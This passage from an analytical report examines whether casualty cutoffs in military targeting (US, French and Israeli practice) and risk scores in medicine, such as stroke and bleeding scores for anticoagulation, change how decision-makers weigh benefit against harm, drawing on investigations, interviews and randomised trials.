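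The reply shows that officers consider what a target is worth, but it is less convincing on whether anyone compares that worth with the harm expected from a particular strike. Officers may judge the headquarters valuable early in the cycle and receive the estimate of three casualties later, but no step on the worksheet compares the two. Whoever set the NCV compared harm with advantage, but in advance and for many strikes at once. The comparison for this headquarters and this apartment building happens only if the commander makes it, perhaps with a lawyer's help, after the analyst has finished.

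A strike rated "high" must go to a more senior person for a second review, while one rated "low" needs no second review, even if the target is only a half-empty store of uniforms. The Joint Chiefs also tell commanders not to use the CDM as the sole justification for delaying or impeding an attack on a lawful target. They don't warn as directly against treating a "low" as sufficient reason to strike, although their general statement that the estimate is only one input covers both mistakes.

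### The French version

The French method, set out in CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), has the same five levels as the one US forces and NATO use and is fully interoperable with it. In the French method, each level corresponds to a rank of decision-maker, so a strike needs approval from a higher authority as the analysis moves from level 1 to level 5. The US instruction ties the final referral to the NCV instead.

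The French also make the first judgment about tolerable risk more visible. The defence staff in Paris sets the risk to civilians that applies at levels 1 to 4, such as 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and can change it between theatres of operations. At level 5 the risk is no longer constant, and CICDE warns that whoever approves the strike must be "highly aware" of this and of the damage the strike will cause.

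CICDE describes weighing risk against military advantage as a sliding scale, on which an undeniable military objective can justify more risk to civilians and a weak one cannot justify significant losses. Under the doctrine, planners should also make a particular effort to estimate indirect harm, such as harm to hospital patients when a strike on a power plant cuts the hospital's electricity. The US formula would miss those patients because it counts people in affected floor space.

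CICDE mentions no casualty cutoff, though French rules of engagement could contain one. A senior French officer with an estimate of three casualties therefore has no number in the doctrine to compare it with and has to consider what the target is worth. This leaves more room for judgment, but also for the disagreement that Statman and colleagues found, since two officers could approve very different numbers of casualties for the same headquarters. The US removed the NCV from its own doctrine in 2018.

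## Did casualty cutoffs change what commanders decided?

In a brief explanation of why the Pentagon dropped the NCV, a spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily, "We did not find them to be either effective or useful." He didn't say what the cutoffs were supposed to be effective at, and he gave no figures. People who worked with the NCV or campaigned about it disagree about its results and about whether it was meant to protect civilians or to protect commanders from their lawyers.

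### Why did the military want a number?

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who later helped run the war against Islamic State (ISIS), traces the cutoff to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. He headed the operations cell for Predator drones when one found the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, walking from his house to his car in Kandahar. The general in command wanted to fire. A lawyer at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the regional headquarters in Florida, objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards but couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away.

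A few months later, CENTCOM held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. As Gersten describes the idea, a general with a limit of six who saw four bystanders could fire without further argument, and the lawyers would have to stand down. Before 2001, he says, commanders had made a judgment call. Drones changed that because lawyers and staff far from the battlefield could watch the same video as the commander and had time to debate it.

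This account is one participant's recollection about twenty years later, but if Gersten is right, the NCV began as a way to give commanders more freedom. With a limit of six, the general didn't need to settle whether the four men were bodyguards or neighbours. Leaving that open may be reasonable when the target is the head of the Taliban, but four civilian deaths might well be excessive for a minor fighter. Gersten thinks the number was a poor substitute for a commander's judgment because it doesn't reflect the speed and confusion of war.

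### From thirty to zero and back up

Cutoffs were normally secret, so outsiders know about them mainly from leaks and officials' memories. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* drew on WikiLeaks documents and on military and intelligence sources. Military Times interviewed six anonymous Defense Department officials in 2016. In *Guest Post*, the law professor Gregory McNeal summarised research based on interviews and official documents, some of them leaked.

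| War | Reported cutoff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, about 2005 | Defense secretary decides at 30 or more | McNeal |
| Iraq, from 2007 | As high as 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, about 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, about 2010 | Defense secretary decides at 1 or more | McNeal |
| Iraq and Syria, early war against ISIS | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
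| Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | Up to 10 in some areas | Military Times |

The two figures for Afghanistan may both be right, because different forces and operations in the same war could have different cutoffs. The date of the last change is also uncertain. Defense Daily puts the loosening at the end of 2016, but the officials who spoke to Military Times said it began in the autumn of 2015. *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a coalition spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, announced one part of the loosening, which he called an "incremental" change. It let the commander of the task force fighting ISIS, or his deputy, decide how much risk to civilians was acceptable, which had been the decision of the head of CENTCOM.

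Cutoffs also varied with the target. Gersten recalls a cutoff of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander, and the officials in 2016 described a sliding scale that depended on the target's value and location. Statman and colleagues found no shared answer to how many deaths a given military gain can justify, and such a scale supplies one. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that neither law nor doctrine contains a table making a command post "worth five civilian casualties". A graded NCV came close to being that table, although on paper it determined only who had to approve the strike.

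### Did the cutoff stop any strikes?

In 2015 and 2016 Gersten was the task force's deputy commander for operations and intelligence. When he expected a strike to exceed the cutoff, he asked for a higher limit. He says he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of CENTCOM, to request authority for fifteen casualties, and that Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best.

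If so, Austin's review changed none of the decisions that Gersten referred to him, but the cutoff could still have changed others. An officer is unlikely to ask a general to approve a marginal target. He can instead choose a smaller bomb, wait until the street is empty or drop the idea, and no refusal is recorded. We would expect a perfect approval rate if Gersten asked only when he had a strong case, but also if Austin would have approved anything, which would make the second review a formality.

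Other officers do recall targets that commanders chose not to strike. One who had recently retired told Military Times that by September 2014 or soon after, commanders had located seven ISIS headquarters buildings in Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, but left them alone because an attack would have killed or wounded bystanders. Pilots, military leaders and congressional officials told BuzzFeed News that the zero-casualty policy severely limited the number of strikes. David Deptula, a retired general who had helped direct the air war in Afghanistan, argued to Defense Daily that this restraint backfired by giving ISIS more time to commit atrocities. A former senior military official said that announcing a zero limit gave fighters a reason to keep women and children in their cars.

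These critics agree with the cutoff's defenders that a low number restrained commanders. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian harm, considers this the cutoff's main benefit. He says cutoffs make commanders think about people they never meet, and that there is "strong evidence" that a lower cutoff means a better outcome for civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, makes the more modest claim that the cutoff forced officials entering a new conflict to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. That could be true even if every later request to exceed the cutoff was approved.

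The most direct sign that the cutoff replaced judgment is second-hand. An intelligence official told BuzzFeed News about asking members of a special operations drone team how they decided that too many civilians were present. One replied that as long as the number was under ten, "we're good to take the shot." He may have meant only that his team could then approve the strike itself. But if he meant it literally, he was treating any number under ten as acceptable, when the cutoff only determined who had to approve the strike.

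Officers used "NCV" for both the harm they expected and the harm they could cause without asking permission, which made this mistake easier. Gersten would tell his superior that "my NCV is going to be high", meaning the casualties he expected. The officials who spoke to Military Times described parts of Ramadi as having a value of ten or more. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejected the accusation that using an NCV was a war crime, but warned commanders not to treat it as settling, even presumptively, whether to attack.

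### What the casualty counts can't tell us

The evidence so far is testimony, but two official casualty counts let us roughly compare the periods before and after the cutoff was removed. The Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019) dates the instruction that dropped the NCV to 9 April 2018. CENTCOM published the coalition's total for the war up to the end of that month, and the task force published the total eleven months later in CJTF-OIR (2019). Subtracting the first total from the second gives the second row below.

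| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths added to the count | Deaths per 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 to April 2018 | 29,358 | 892 | 3.0 |
| May 2018 to March 2019 | 5,106 | 399 | 7.8 |

In this table, deaths per strike more than doubled after the NCV was removed, but that doesn't establish that strikes became deadlier. The coalition added a death to its total when it accepted a report, which might be long after the strike. In April 2018 it still had 476 open reports from earlier months, so many of the 399 deaths could date from before the change. The fighting had also moved to other places, which alone could change the number of deaths per strike.

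The effect of loosening the cutoffs in 2015 and 2016 is just as hard to determine. Civilian deaths would probably have risen under any cutoff, because Coalition aircraft dropped 3,227 bombs in November 2015, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and the campaign then moved into two large cities, Mosul and Raqqa.

A Pentagon review could have separated these causes. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered it in late 2017 to examine civilian casualties from US strikes in the Middle East and Africa between 2015 and 2017. The Cipher Brief reports that the reviewers did not consider the delegation of strike authority a major factor in the rise in casualties during the war against ISIS. But Just Security quotes a footnote saying that they do not try to explain what caused the rise. It is hard to see how they could confidently dismiss delegation without investigating the other causes.

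Earlier falls in casualties have the same problem, because commanders were changing other things too. Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey (2025), in *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations*, describe how US forces in Iraq dealt with shootings at checkpoints and near convoys. From 2005 they made units report every civilian casualty, looked for common risk factors and told troops what they had found. By 2006 the numbers had fallen. In Afghanistan, according to McNeal, casualties fell dramatically after a special operations commander restricted air strikes on compounds. Neither measure was a casualty cutoff, so a low NCV can't take all the credit for low casualties in these wars. (These are before-and-after comparisons as well, and other things may have changed at the checkpoints.)

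### The strike in west Mosul

Even a strictly enforced cutoff depends on the casualty estimate. On 17 March 2017, two ISIS snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul were threatening Iraqi special forces within 65 metres. A US aircraft dropped a 558-pound bomb with a delayed fuse on the building, and more than 100 civilians inside died. According to the US investigation, the bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that ISIS had planted there.

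Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, told investigators that his team had not made even an informal estimate just beforehand, according to declassified documents reported by Defense Daily. The threat to the Iraqi troops was immediate, and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were probably not in the building. CENTCOM also received conflicting information before the strike about whether the risk was high.

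A full estimate might also have been too low, because the formula omits secondary explosions and its density tables assume normal use, so they don't account for people sheltering from a battle. An analyst who believed the building was nearly empty would have produced a figure below almost any cutoff.

The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson would have made a "drastically different" proportionality assessment, and refused the strike, if he had known about the people inside. Isler was judging a colleague in the same coalition, but his conclusion is believable, since few commanders would knowingly kill a hundred civilians to stop two snipers. It suggests that Richardson misjudged the strike because he didn't know civilians were there, not because he had stopped weighing harm to them. This is a good reason to improve the estimates, but it has little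 bearing on where the cutoff should be.

John Emery, a scholar who has written about casualty software, was harsher, telling Defense Daily that the United States had negligently assumed away a foreseeable danger. He said proper care meant using the smallest possible bomb, even if it might fail to destroy the target. The strike director said his team had bombs designed to limit collateral damage but normally saved them for schools, mosques and hospitals. The team had little reason to use one on a building it believed was almost empty, so that mistaken belief affected the choice of weapon as well as the approval of the strike.

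A similar explosion happened in June 2015, when the Dutch air force, part of the same coalition, bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The secondary explosion killed at least 70 civilians and injured hundreds. A Dutch commission of inquiry later blamed failures of intelligence and oversight, including a misreading of the area around the target.

### Did anyone compare the estimates with the deaths?

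Commanders can't know whether casualty estimates are accurate unless someone compares them with real outcomes. A 2010 study for the Joint Staff recommended doing this. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote it, repeated the recommendation in a 2018 study that described the estimation process as rigorous but "never" calibrated with real-world data. He told Defense Daily that nobody had been responsible for this work or had money to do it.

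Howard, the Pentagon spokesman, replied that it is generally not practical to produce statistics on how well one tool reduces civilian casualties, because so many things affect them, including what the enemy does. Lewis strongly disagreed, and considered such statistics both practical and necessary because he had seen differences between predicted and actual harm.

The two men were partly answering different questions. Howard was right that it is hard to show how many lives a tool saved, because that requires knowing what commanders would have done without it. But checking the tool's calibration only requires comparing its estimates with the casualties that followed. An error can be measured even if the enemy's behaviour explains it.

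Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that he had not seen the Pentagon make this comparison in more than twenty years. He said his team in 2003 used census figures that were probably very old. He concluded that an untested model made the NCV nearly pointless, since a cutoff of ten means little if an estimate of eight could really be two or forty. Woods had similar doubts about the estimates but wanted to keep the cutoff, because he thought commanders with unreliable information needed a firmer check. Both positions are reasonable, because a crude limit can restrain people even when the estimates are poor, but nobody can say how much harm it permits.

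Calibration also requires a reliable count of the casualties, and the usual methods miss many of them. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues cite research on Afghanistan in 2010 that examined 21 cases. In 19 of them, investigators on the ground found civilian casualties that aerial video had missed. Those cases came from ground investigations, so they don't give the error rate for all strikes. But if analysts see nobody in a building before a strike, and drone video shows no bodies in the rubble afterwards, a prediction of zero casualties can appear accurate even if people were killed inside.

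The people who reviewed reports of civilian casualties had their own reasons to find none. *Geographic Combatant Command Procedures for Civilian Casualty Assessments* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) describes the boards of ten to fifteen people that reviewed these reports in Afghanistan until 2019. Most members came from the unit that had carried out the strike. One official admitted that someone who had helped identify the target might be more inclined to believe that no civilians had died. In April 2018, the coalition fighting ISIS completed 159 assessments and found five reports credible. Many of the other reports may have been false, but the 2018 reviewers acknowledged that some standards for checking outside reports could seem restrictive.

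Journalists who went to the sites found far more deaths. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, surveyed three areas of northern Iraq for The New York Times Magazine and found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's figure for the war was about one in 157. The three areas had seen heavy fighting and may not represent the whole campaign, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Khan and The New York Times then used information requests and lawsuits to obtain the military's confidential assessments, which Airwars has been matching with its own records.

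### Why did civilians die?

An NCV can affect only the harm that commanders expect, so if most deaths are surprises, even a cutoff of zero will prevent few of them. McNeal, in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, reports that fewer than 1 percent of planned strikes that followed the CDM harmed civilians. He attributes 70 percent of those incidents to misidentified targets, 22 percent to weapons that malfunctioned and 8 percent to a deliberate decision that the military advantage outweighed the harm. By these figures, fewer than one in 1,250 of these strikes (8 percent of 1 percent) caused civilian harm that commanders had knowingly accepted.

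McNeal explains elsewhere that these percentages come from a single CENTCOM data set, which covered only planned strikes. Most strikes against ISIS were "dynamic", meaning that commanders had to react quickly, as in west Mosul. His data also presumably depended on the military itself detecting casualties, so the 1 percent could be much too low.

McNeal's categories add up to 100 percent without a separate share for strikes in which the target was correct, the weapon worked and the estimate was wrong. His list of ways that accidents happen includes a family travelling unexpectedly in the target's car and walls too thin to stop the blast, but he counts such cases under misidentification or errant weapons. His figures therefore can't show how often the formula failed.

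Other sources disagree about the role of misidentification in civilian casualties. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), Khan reported that the military blamed it for only 4 percent of the cases in its files on the war against ISIS. At the sites she visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, the 2018 reviewers concluded that the procedures for identifying targets did not increase the risk to civilians, but two of them dissented. They objected that the review relied on interviews, and that military personnel usually don't know when they have attacked the wrong people.

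### Numerical allowances in Gaza

The reported cutoffs were much higher in Israel's war in Gaza. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Patrick Kingsley and colleagues, The New York Times, 2024) describes an order that Israel's military leadership gave on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could often approve a strike only if they expected it to harm no civilians. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more.

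For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilians to be killed in a strike on a junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. They also said an AI system had marked many of the junior fighters as targets.

Israel's military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently acted lawfully in a war with few parallels. Responding to the reporting on Lavender, it said that officers assess each strike's expected advantage and harm individually, not by category, and do not attack when the harm would be excessive.

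The main disagreement is therefore about whether officers still weighed each strike that fell below the allowance or simply approved it. Outsiders cannot tell without the files on refused strikes, which Israel has not published.

The death toll can't show whether the cutoffs changed commanders' decisions either, because the order of 7 October raised the casualty limits and also let officers attack thousands of targets that had not been priorities before. The added targets would have increased deaths even under the old limits. Kingsley and colleagues also found that officers often estimated how many people were in a building from mobile phone use across the surrounding area. This method can easily miss a crowded house in a district that most residents have left.

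If the reporting is right, Israeli officers' cautious answers to Statman and colleagues' questionnaire were a poor predictor of what they would approve under new orders.

### US policy since the cutoff

Garlasco argues that the United States replaced the NCV with something better, a cycle in which forces plan for civilian harm, track it, investigate it and change their training. The Pentagon adopted an action plan along these lines in 2022 and a formal instruction in 2023. Congress also required the Pentagon to have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a small office to collect what the forces learned.

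Much of this did not last. The *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), records that the centre's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to 9 by the end of September. The department also stopped building a database of civilian harm. The centre did develop an AI assistant that, in one exercise, cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent, but the report gives no comparable figure for accuracy.

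The policy formally remains in place, and the department maintains that its forces follow standards more protective than the law requires. But current and former national security personnel told Allam (2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*) that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. In August 2026, Rose and Allam (2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*) reported that the government might partly restore the programme. A month later, the United States sent no delegation to a NATO headquarters meeting of a multinational group on civilian harm that it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

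The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen, and attributes 80 of the deaths to one attack on the port of Ras Isa. CENTCOM was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, and the total excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Investigators did not visit the Yemeni sites or interview witnesses, because the area was too contested. The department's accounts of the three strikes don't mention how many casualties the planners had expected, so we can't tell whether someone judged the port of Ras Isa worth 80 expected deaths or the planners' estimate was far too low.

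### What would a comparison group have added?

We can tell without a comparison group that an estimate failed in west Mosul and that low cutoffs sometimes discouraged strikes. Several officers with opposite opinions of the policy agree that low cutoffs had this effect, which makes the claim more credible than if only one of them had made it. But to find out whether the NCV saved lives, and whether commanders stopped weighing harm below it, researchers would have to compare strikes that had different cutoffs but were otherwise similar.

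The US military may have the material for such a study, because it changed its cutoffs over time and set different ones for different targets and areas. Researchers with access to the files could compare similar targets in the same city just before and after a change, or strikes with estimates slightly above and below the cutoff. They would need records of abandoned plans as well as completed strikes, and casualty counts from investigators on the ground. Without such a study, the Pentagon's statement that cutoffs were neither effective nor useful is no better supported than Woods's claim that they protected civilians.

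## Did risk scores change how doctors weigh benefit against harm?

Researchers have tested medical risk scores by randomly giving them to some doctors and not to others, which nobody did with the NCV. Medicine also has an explicit rule for turning a risk estimate into a decision, which makes it easy to distinguish the estimate from the weighing of benefit against harm.

### From a probability to a treatment

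A doctor often has to choose a treatment before she knows whether the patient has the disease. In 1975 two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how probable the disease must be for treatment to be worthwhile. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is higher than

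H / (H + B)

If H is 1 and B is 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. Suppose she treats 100 patients who each have a 20 percent chance of the disease. About 20 of them gain 4 units each and the other 80 lose 1 unit each, so the gains and losses are both 80 and treatment has no net benefit. If the chance is 30 percent, the gains are 120 and the losses 70.

How probable a disease must be before doctors treat it depends on the harm of leaving it untreated and the harm of the treatment. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, they want to be almost certain. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. Pauker and Kassirer later added tests to the rule, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). When a test is available,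 the doctor does nothing below a lower threshold of probability, treats at once above a higher one, and tests in between.

A risk score gives only the probability. Someone still has to judge how much harm a needless treatment does (H) and how much good treating a real case does (B). In Morgan and colleagues' survey, the typical estimate of one man's chance of a urinary infection was 80 percent, but the correct figure was at most about 8 percent. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 20 percent would prescribe antibiotics on the first figure and not on the second. But a doctor who thinks that treating a real infection does 19 times as much good as a needless prescription does harm has a threshold of 5 percent, so she should prescribe at either 80 or 8 percent.

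Doctors seem to follow the rule roughly. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, six invented cases of leukaemia or a blood clot in the lung. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm. The researchers had stated the calculated threshold before the first case, so nobody needed to work it out. Even so, a model that combined the calculation with regret and intuition fitted the answers better than the calculation alone. The study was small and hypothetical, but it suggests that doctors given a threshold don't simply apply it.

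### What a guideline cutoff assumes

Preventive drugs need a different version of the rule, because the question is whether something will happen to the patient, not whether she already has a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derived one. In simpler notation, a drug is worth taking if the patient's risk without it is higher than

w × h / r

where h is the extra risk of harm from the drug, r is the proportion of bad events it prevents, and w is how bad the harm is compared with the event.

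Their example is rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant used to prevent another clot in people who have already had one in a leg or lung. In the trial they used, the drug prevented 81 percent of new clots and caused extra bleeding in 4.8 percent of patients. Someone who considers a bleed and a clot equally bad has a w of 1, so the drug is worth taking if their risk of another clot is above a threshold of 0.048 ÷ 0.812, or 5.9 percent. Earlier research had found that most patients thought a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. Some would have accepted 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, so their threshold is 0.3 percent. Others would not accept any extra bleeding, so no risk of a clot would be high enough for them to take the drug.

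A guideline with a single cutoff gives all patients the same w. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* quotes British guidance from 2007 that recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for adults with at least a 20 percent chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Statins reduce that chance by about a quarter, so treating 100 people at the cutoff for ten years would prevent about five heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The guidance implied that a smaller benefit wasn't worth the side effects, the cost and the trouble of taking daily pills. In 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) halved the cutoff to 10 percent, so preventing two or three events was now enough to justify treatment. Statins had become much cheaper, which is a good reason for a health service to lower the cutoff. But a patient with a 15 percent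 risk now qualified for statins even if her health and her view of taking daily pills hadn't changed.

Guideline writers can fairly defend using a cutoff, because a doctor with ten minutes per patient can't work out everyone's w and a public health service has to treat similar patients alike. The guidance also told doctors to offer statins, which patients can refuse, so the cutoff determines who gets the offer. It replaces the patient's judgment only if doctors prescribe the drug routinely instead of offering it, or if people below the cutoff never learn that they could have had it.

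### Two scores for one patient

In atrial fibrillation, doctors have scores for both benefit and harm. The usual stroke score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, blood vessel disease, being female and being 65 to 74. It gives two points each for an earlier stroke and for being 75 or older. The 78-year-old woman from the start of the report therefore gets three points for her age and sex alone. Most of the trials below used guidelines that firmly recommend an anticoagulant for women with three or more points and men with two or more.

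Her HAS-BLED score is also three. European and US guidelines advise doctors against weighing the two scores against each other. *Individualised prediction of major bleeding in patients with atrial fibrillation* explains that stroke risk alone determines whether to start the drug, and that the bleeding score is for identifying dangers a doctor can reduce. In this case the obvious one is the aspirin. If the woman can safely stop taking it, her bleeding score falls to two.

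There is a good reason the guidelines treat the scores so differently. HAS-BLED estimates how often patients like her bleed, including bleeding that would happen without an anticoagulant, whereas h in the formula is only the bleeding that the drug adds. *A bleeding score identifies who bleeds, not who benefits* (Zhou, Liu and Hua, 2026) discusses a study of people who developed atrial fibrillation after heart bypass surgery and received no early anticoagulant. In the group with the highest bleeding scores, 3.6 percent had a major bleed within a year anyway.

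Confusing total bleeding with the bleeding the drug causes can reverse the decision. Patients with the woman's score have 3.7 bleeds per hundred a year. Suppose that 2.5 of these would happen without the drug, so that it adds only 1.2, and that her risk of stroke without it is 4 percent a year (the 2.5 and the 4 percent are invented). Anticoagulants prevent about 65 percent of strokes. If she considers a bleed as bad as a stroke, her threshold is 1.2 ÷ 0.65, or 1.8 percent, and she should take the drug. A doctor who puts the whole 3.7 into the formula gets a threshold of 5.7 percent and advises against it. *Individualised prediction* notes that nobody knows what share of the bleeding the drugs cause, so the doctor can't look up the correct h. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of the HAS-BLED Bleeding Score in VKA- or DOAC-Treated Patients*, some doctors use a high score as an excuse to withhold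 treatment.

A rule based on stroke risk alone avoids this mistake, but it doesn't account for patients who mind bleeding more than most. With the same invented figures, a woman who considers a bleed three times as bad as a stroke has a threshold of 5.5 percent and should refuse. She may be unusual, since patients in one study were more willing than physicians to risk bleeding. *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues, 2001) reports interviews with 61 Canadian patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation and 63 physicians who treated it. On average, the patients would accept 17 extra bleeds per hundred people over two years of warfarin, an older anticoagulant, while the physicians would accept 10. The patients also required fewer prevented strokes to consider the drug worthwhile, 1.8 per hundred compared with 2.5 for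 the physicians.

*Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2015) found wide variation among both patients and physicians, and concluded that a doctor and her patient will often disagree. In a Japanese survey, *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, patients rated a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, and physicians' preferences differed from theirs. A doctor who uses her own w without saying so may therefore refuse a drug that the patient would have chosen.

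### Did seeing the scores change prescribing?

Risk scores could have changed many doctors' judgments, because the two often differed. *Lack of Concordance Between Empirical Scores and Physician Assessments* compared scores with doctors' own ratings for 10,094 American patients with atrial fibrillation in 2010 and 2011. An older stroke score rated 72 percent of the patients high risk, while their doctors rated only 16 percent that way. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since doctors had to reserve "high" for a risk above 6 percent, while the score used it for two points or more. Still, the two sets of ratings agreed little better than chance. Estimates of bleeding risk, whether from a score or a doctor, had little influence on who received an anticoagulant.

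Doctors don't seem to follow the stroke cutoff strictly in ordinary practice either. *Changes in anticoagulant prescription in Dutch patients with recent-onset atrial fibrillation* reports that 92.5 percent of registry patients with a firm recommendation for an anticoagulant received one, but so did 66.7 percent of those whose score showed no raised risk of stroke. The second group was only 4 percent of the patients, and some may have had a good reason for treatment that the score leaves out. But if doctors applied the cutoff mechanically, almost none of that group would have received an anticoagulant.

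*Evaluating the effect of inequalities in oral anti-coagulant prescribing on outcomes*, a Scottish study of 47,427 people with at least two points, found the opposite problem. Those who never received an anticoagulant had similar stroke and bleeding scores to those who did, but they were more often over 85, frail or living in deprived areas. Frailty might be a "broken leg" fact of the kind Meehl described, since neither score includes it, but living in a deprived area is not. Doctors' freedom to depart from the score seems to have allowed deprivation to affect treatment when it should not, though it is unclear from the records how many patients declined the drug themselves.

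To find out what scores do, researchers have to randomise. Four trials in atrial fibrillation tested rather different tools:

- A Dutch trial by Arts and colleagues, described in *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*, showed general practitioners a pop-up recommendation. Some could dismiss it freely, while others had to record a reason.
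- Karlsson, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *A clinical decision support tool for improving adherence to guidelines*, randomised all 43 primary care clinics in a Swedish county. If an eligible patient had no anticoagulant, an alert led the doctor to the patient's yearly stroke risk and a recommendation to consider one.
- Vinson, Warton and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Support Intervention and Anticoagulation for Emergency Department Atrial Fibrillation*, introduced a tool at 13 Californian emergency departments in random order. It displayed the stroke score, the yearly risk and several options, with a link to HAS-BLED. Doctors also received training and monthly feedback.
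- Oldgren, Hijazi and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarker-Based ABC-AF Risk Scores for Personalized Treatment to Reduce Stroke or Death*, gave Swedish doctors separate estimates of stroke and bleeding risk, based partly on blood tests, together with recommendations tailored to each patient.

| Trial | What doctors received | Treated, with the tool | Treated, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and colleagues | Recommendation | 55% | 50% |
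| Karlsson and colleagues | Stroke risk and recommendation | 73.0% | 71.2% |
| Vinson and colleagues | Stroke risk, options and training | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Oldgren and colleagues | Stroke risk, bleeding risk and tailored recommendation | 97.8% | 92.6% |

The trials counted slightly different outcomes (the Dutch figures, for example, are for treatment that followed the guideline), so the rows aren't comparable. The difference within each row was two to five percentage points, and only the two Swedish differences were statistically significant. *Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence to anticoagulant guidelines* (Amin, Ghaly and colleagues, 2024) pooled nine earlier trials with 25,573 patients and found no clear effect on prescribing. Patients whose doctors had a tool were 6 percent more likely to receive an anticoagulant, but the plausible range ran from 2 percent less likely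 to 14 percent more likely.

One reason is that doctors often ignored the tools. In California, doctors opened their tool for only 27 percent of eligible patients. When they opened it, 76 percent of patients started an anticoagulant, compared with 66 percent when they didn't. We can't credit the tool with the whole difference, because doctors who were already thinking of prescribing had more reason to open it.

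All four trials gave doctors advice or options along with the number, so we can't tell whether the estimate or the advice changed their prescribing. There is some evidence for the advice in Oldgren and colleagues' trial, where statin use rose from 43 to 59 percent of patients in the group with the scores and hardly changed in the other group. The scores estimate the risk of strokes and bleeds, which is little help in deciding whether to add a statin, so the tailored recommendations probably caused most of the increase.

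Karlsson and colleagues' main measure of success also can't show whether doctors weighed benefit against harm. It was the share of eligible patients with a prescription, or how often doctors did what the guideline recommends. That share would rise if doctors weighed strokes and bleeds more carefully, but also if they clicked "prescribe" to get rid of the alert. The Swedish tool did ask doctors who declined to record whether the reason was the patient's preference, a medical contraindication or something else. In the trials that Amin and colleagues pooled, recorded reasons for not prescribing included the risk of bleeding (about 21 percent of untreated patients), the patient's refusal (13 percent) and the risk of falls (11 percent), so those doctors were weighing reasons against treatment. The Dutch registry is less reassuring, because the reason for leaving high-risk patients untreated was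 very often "unknown" or "other".

### Did patients have fewer strokes?

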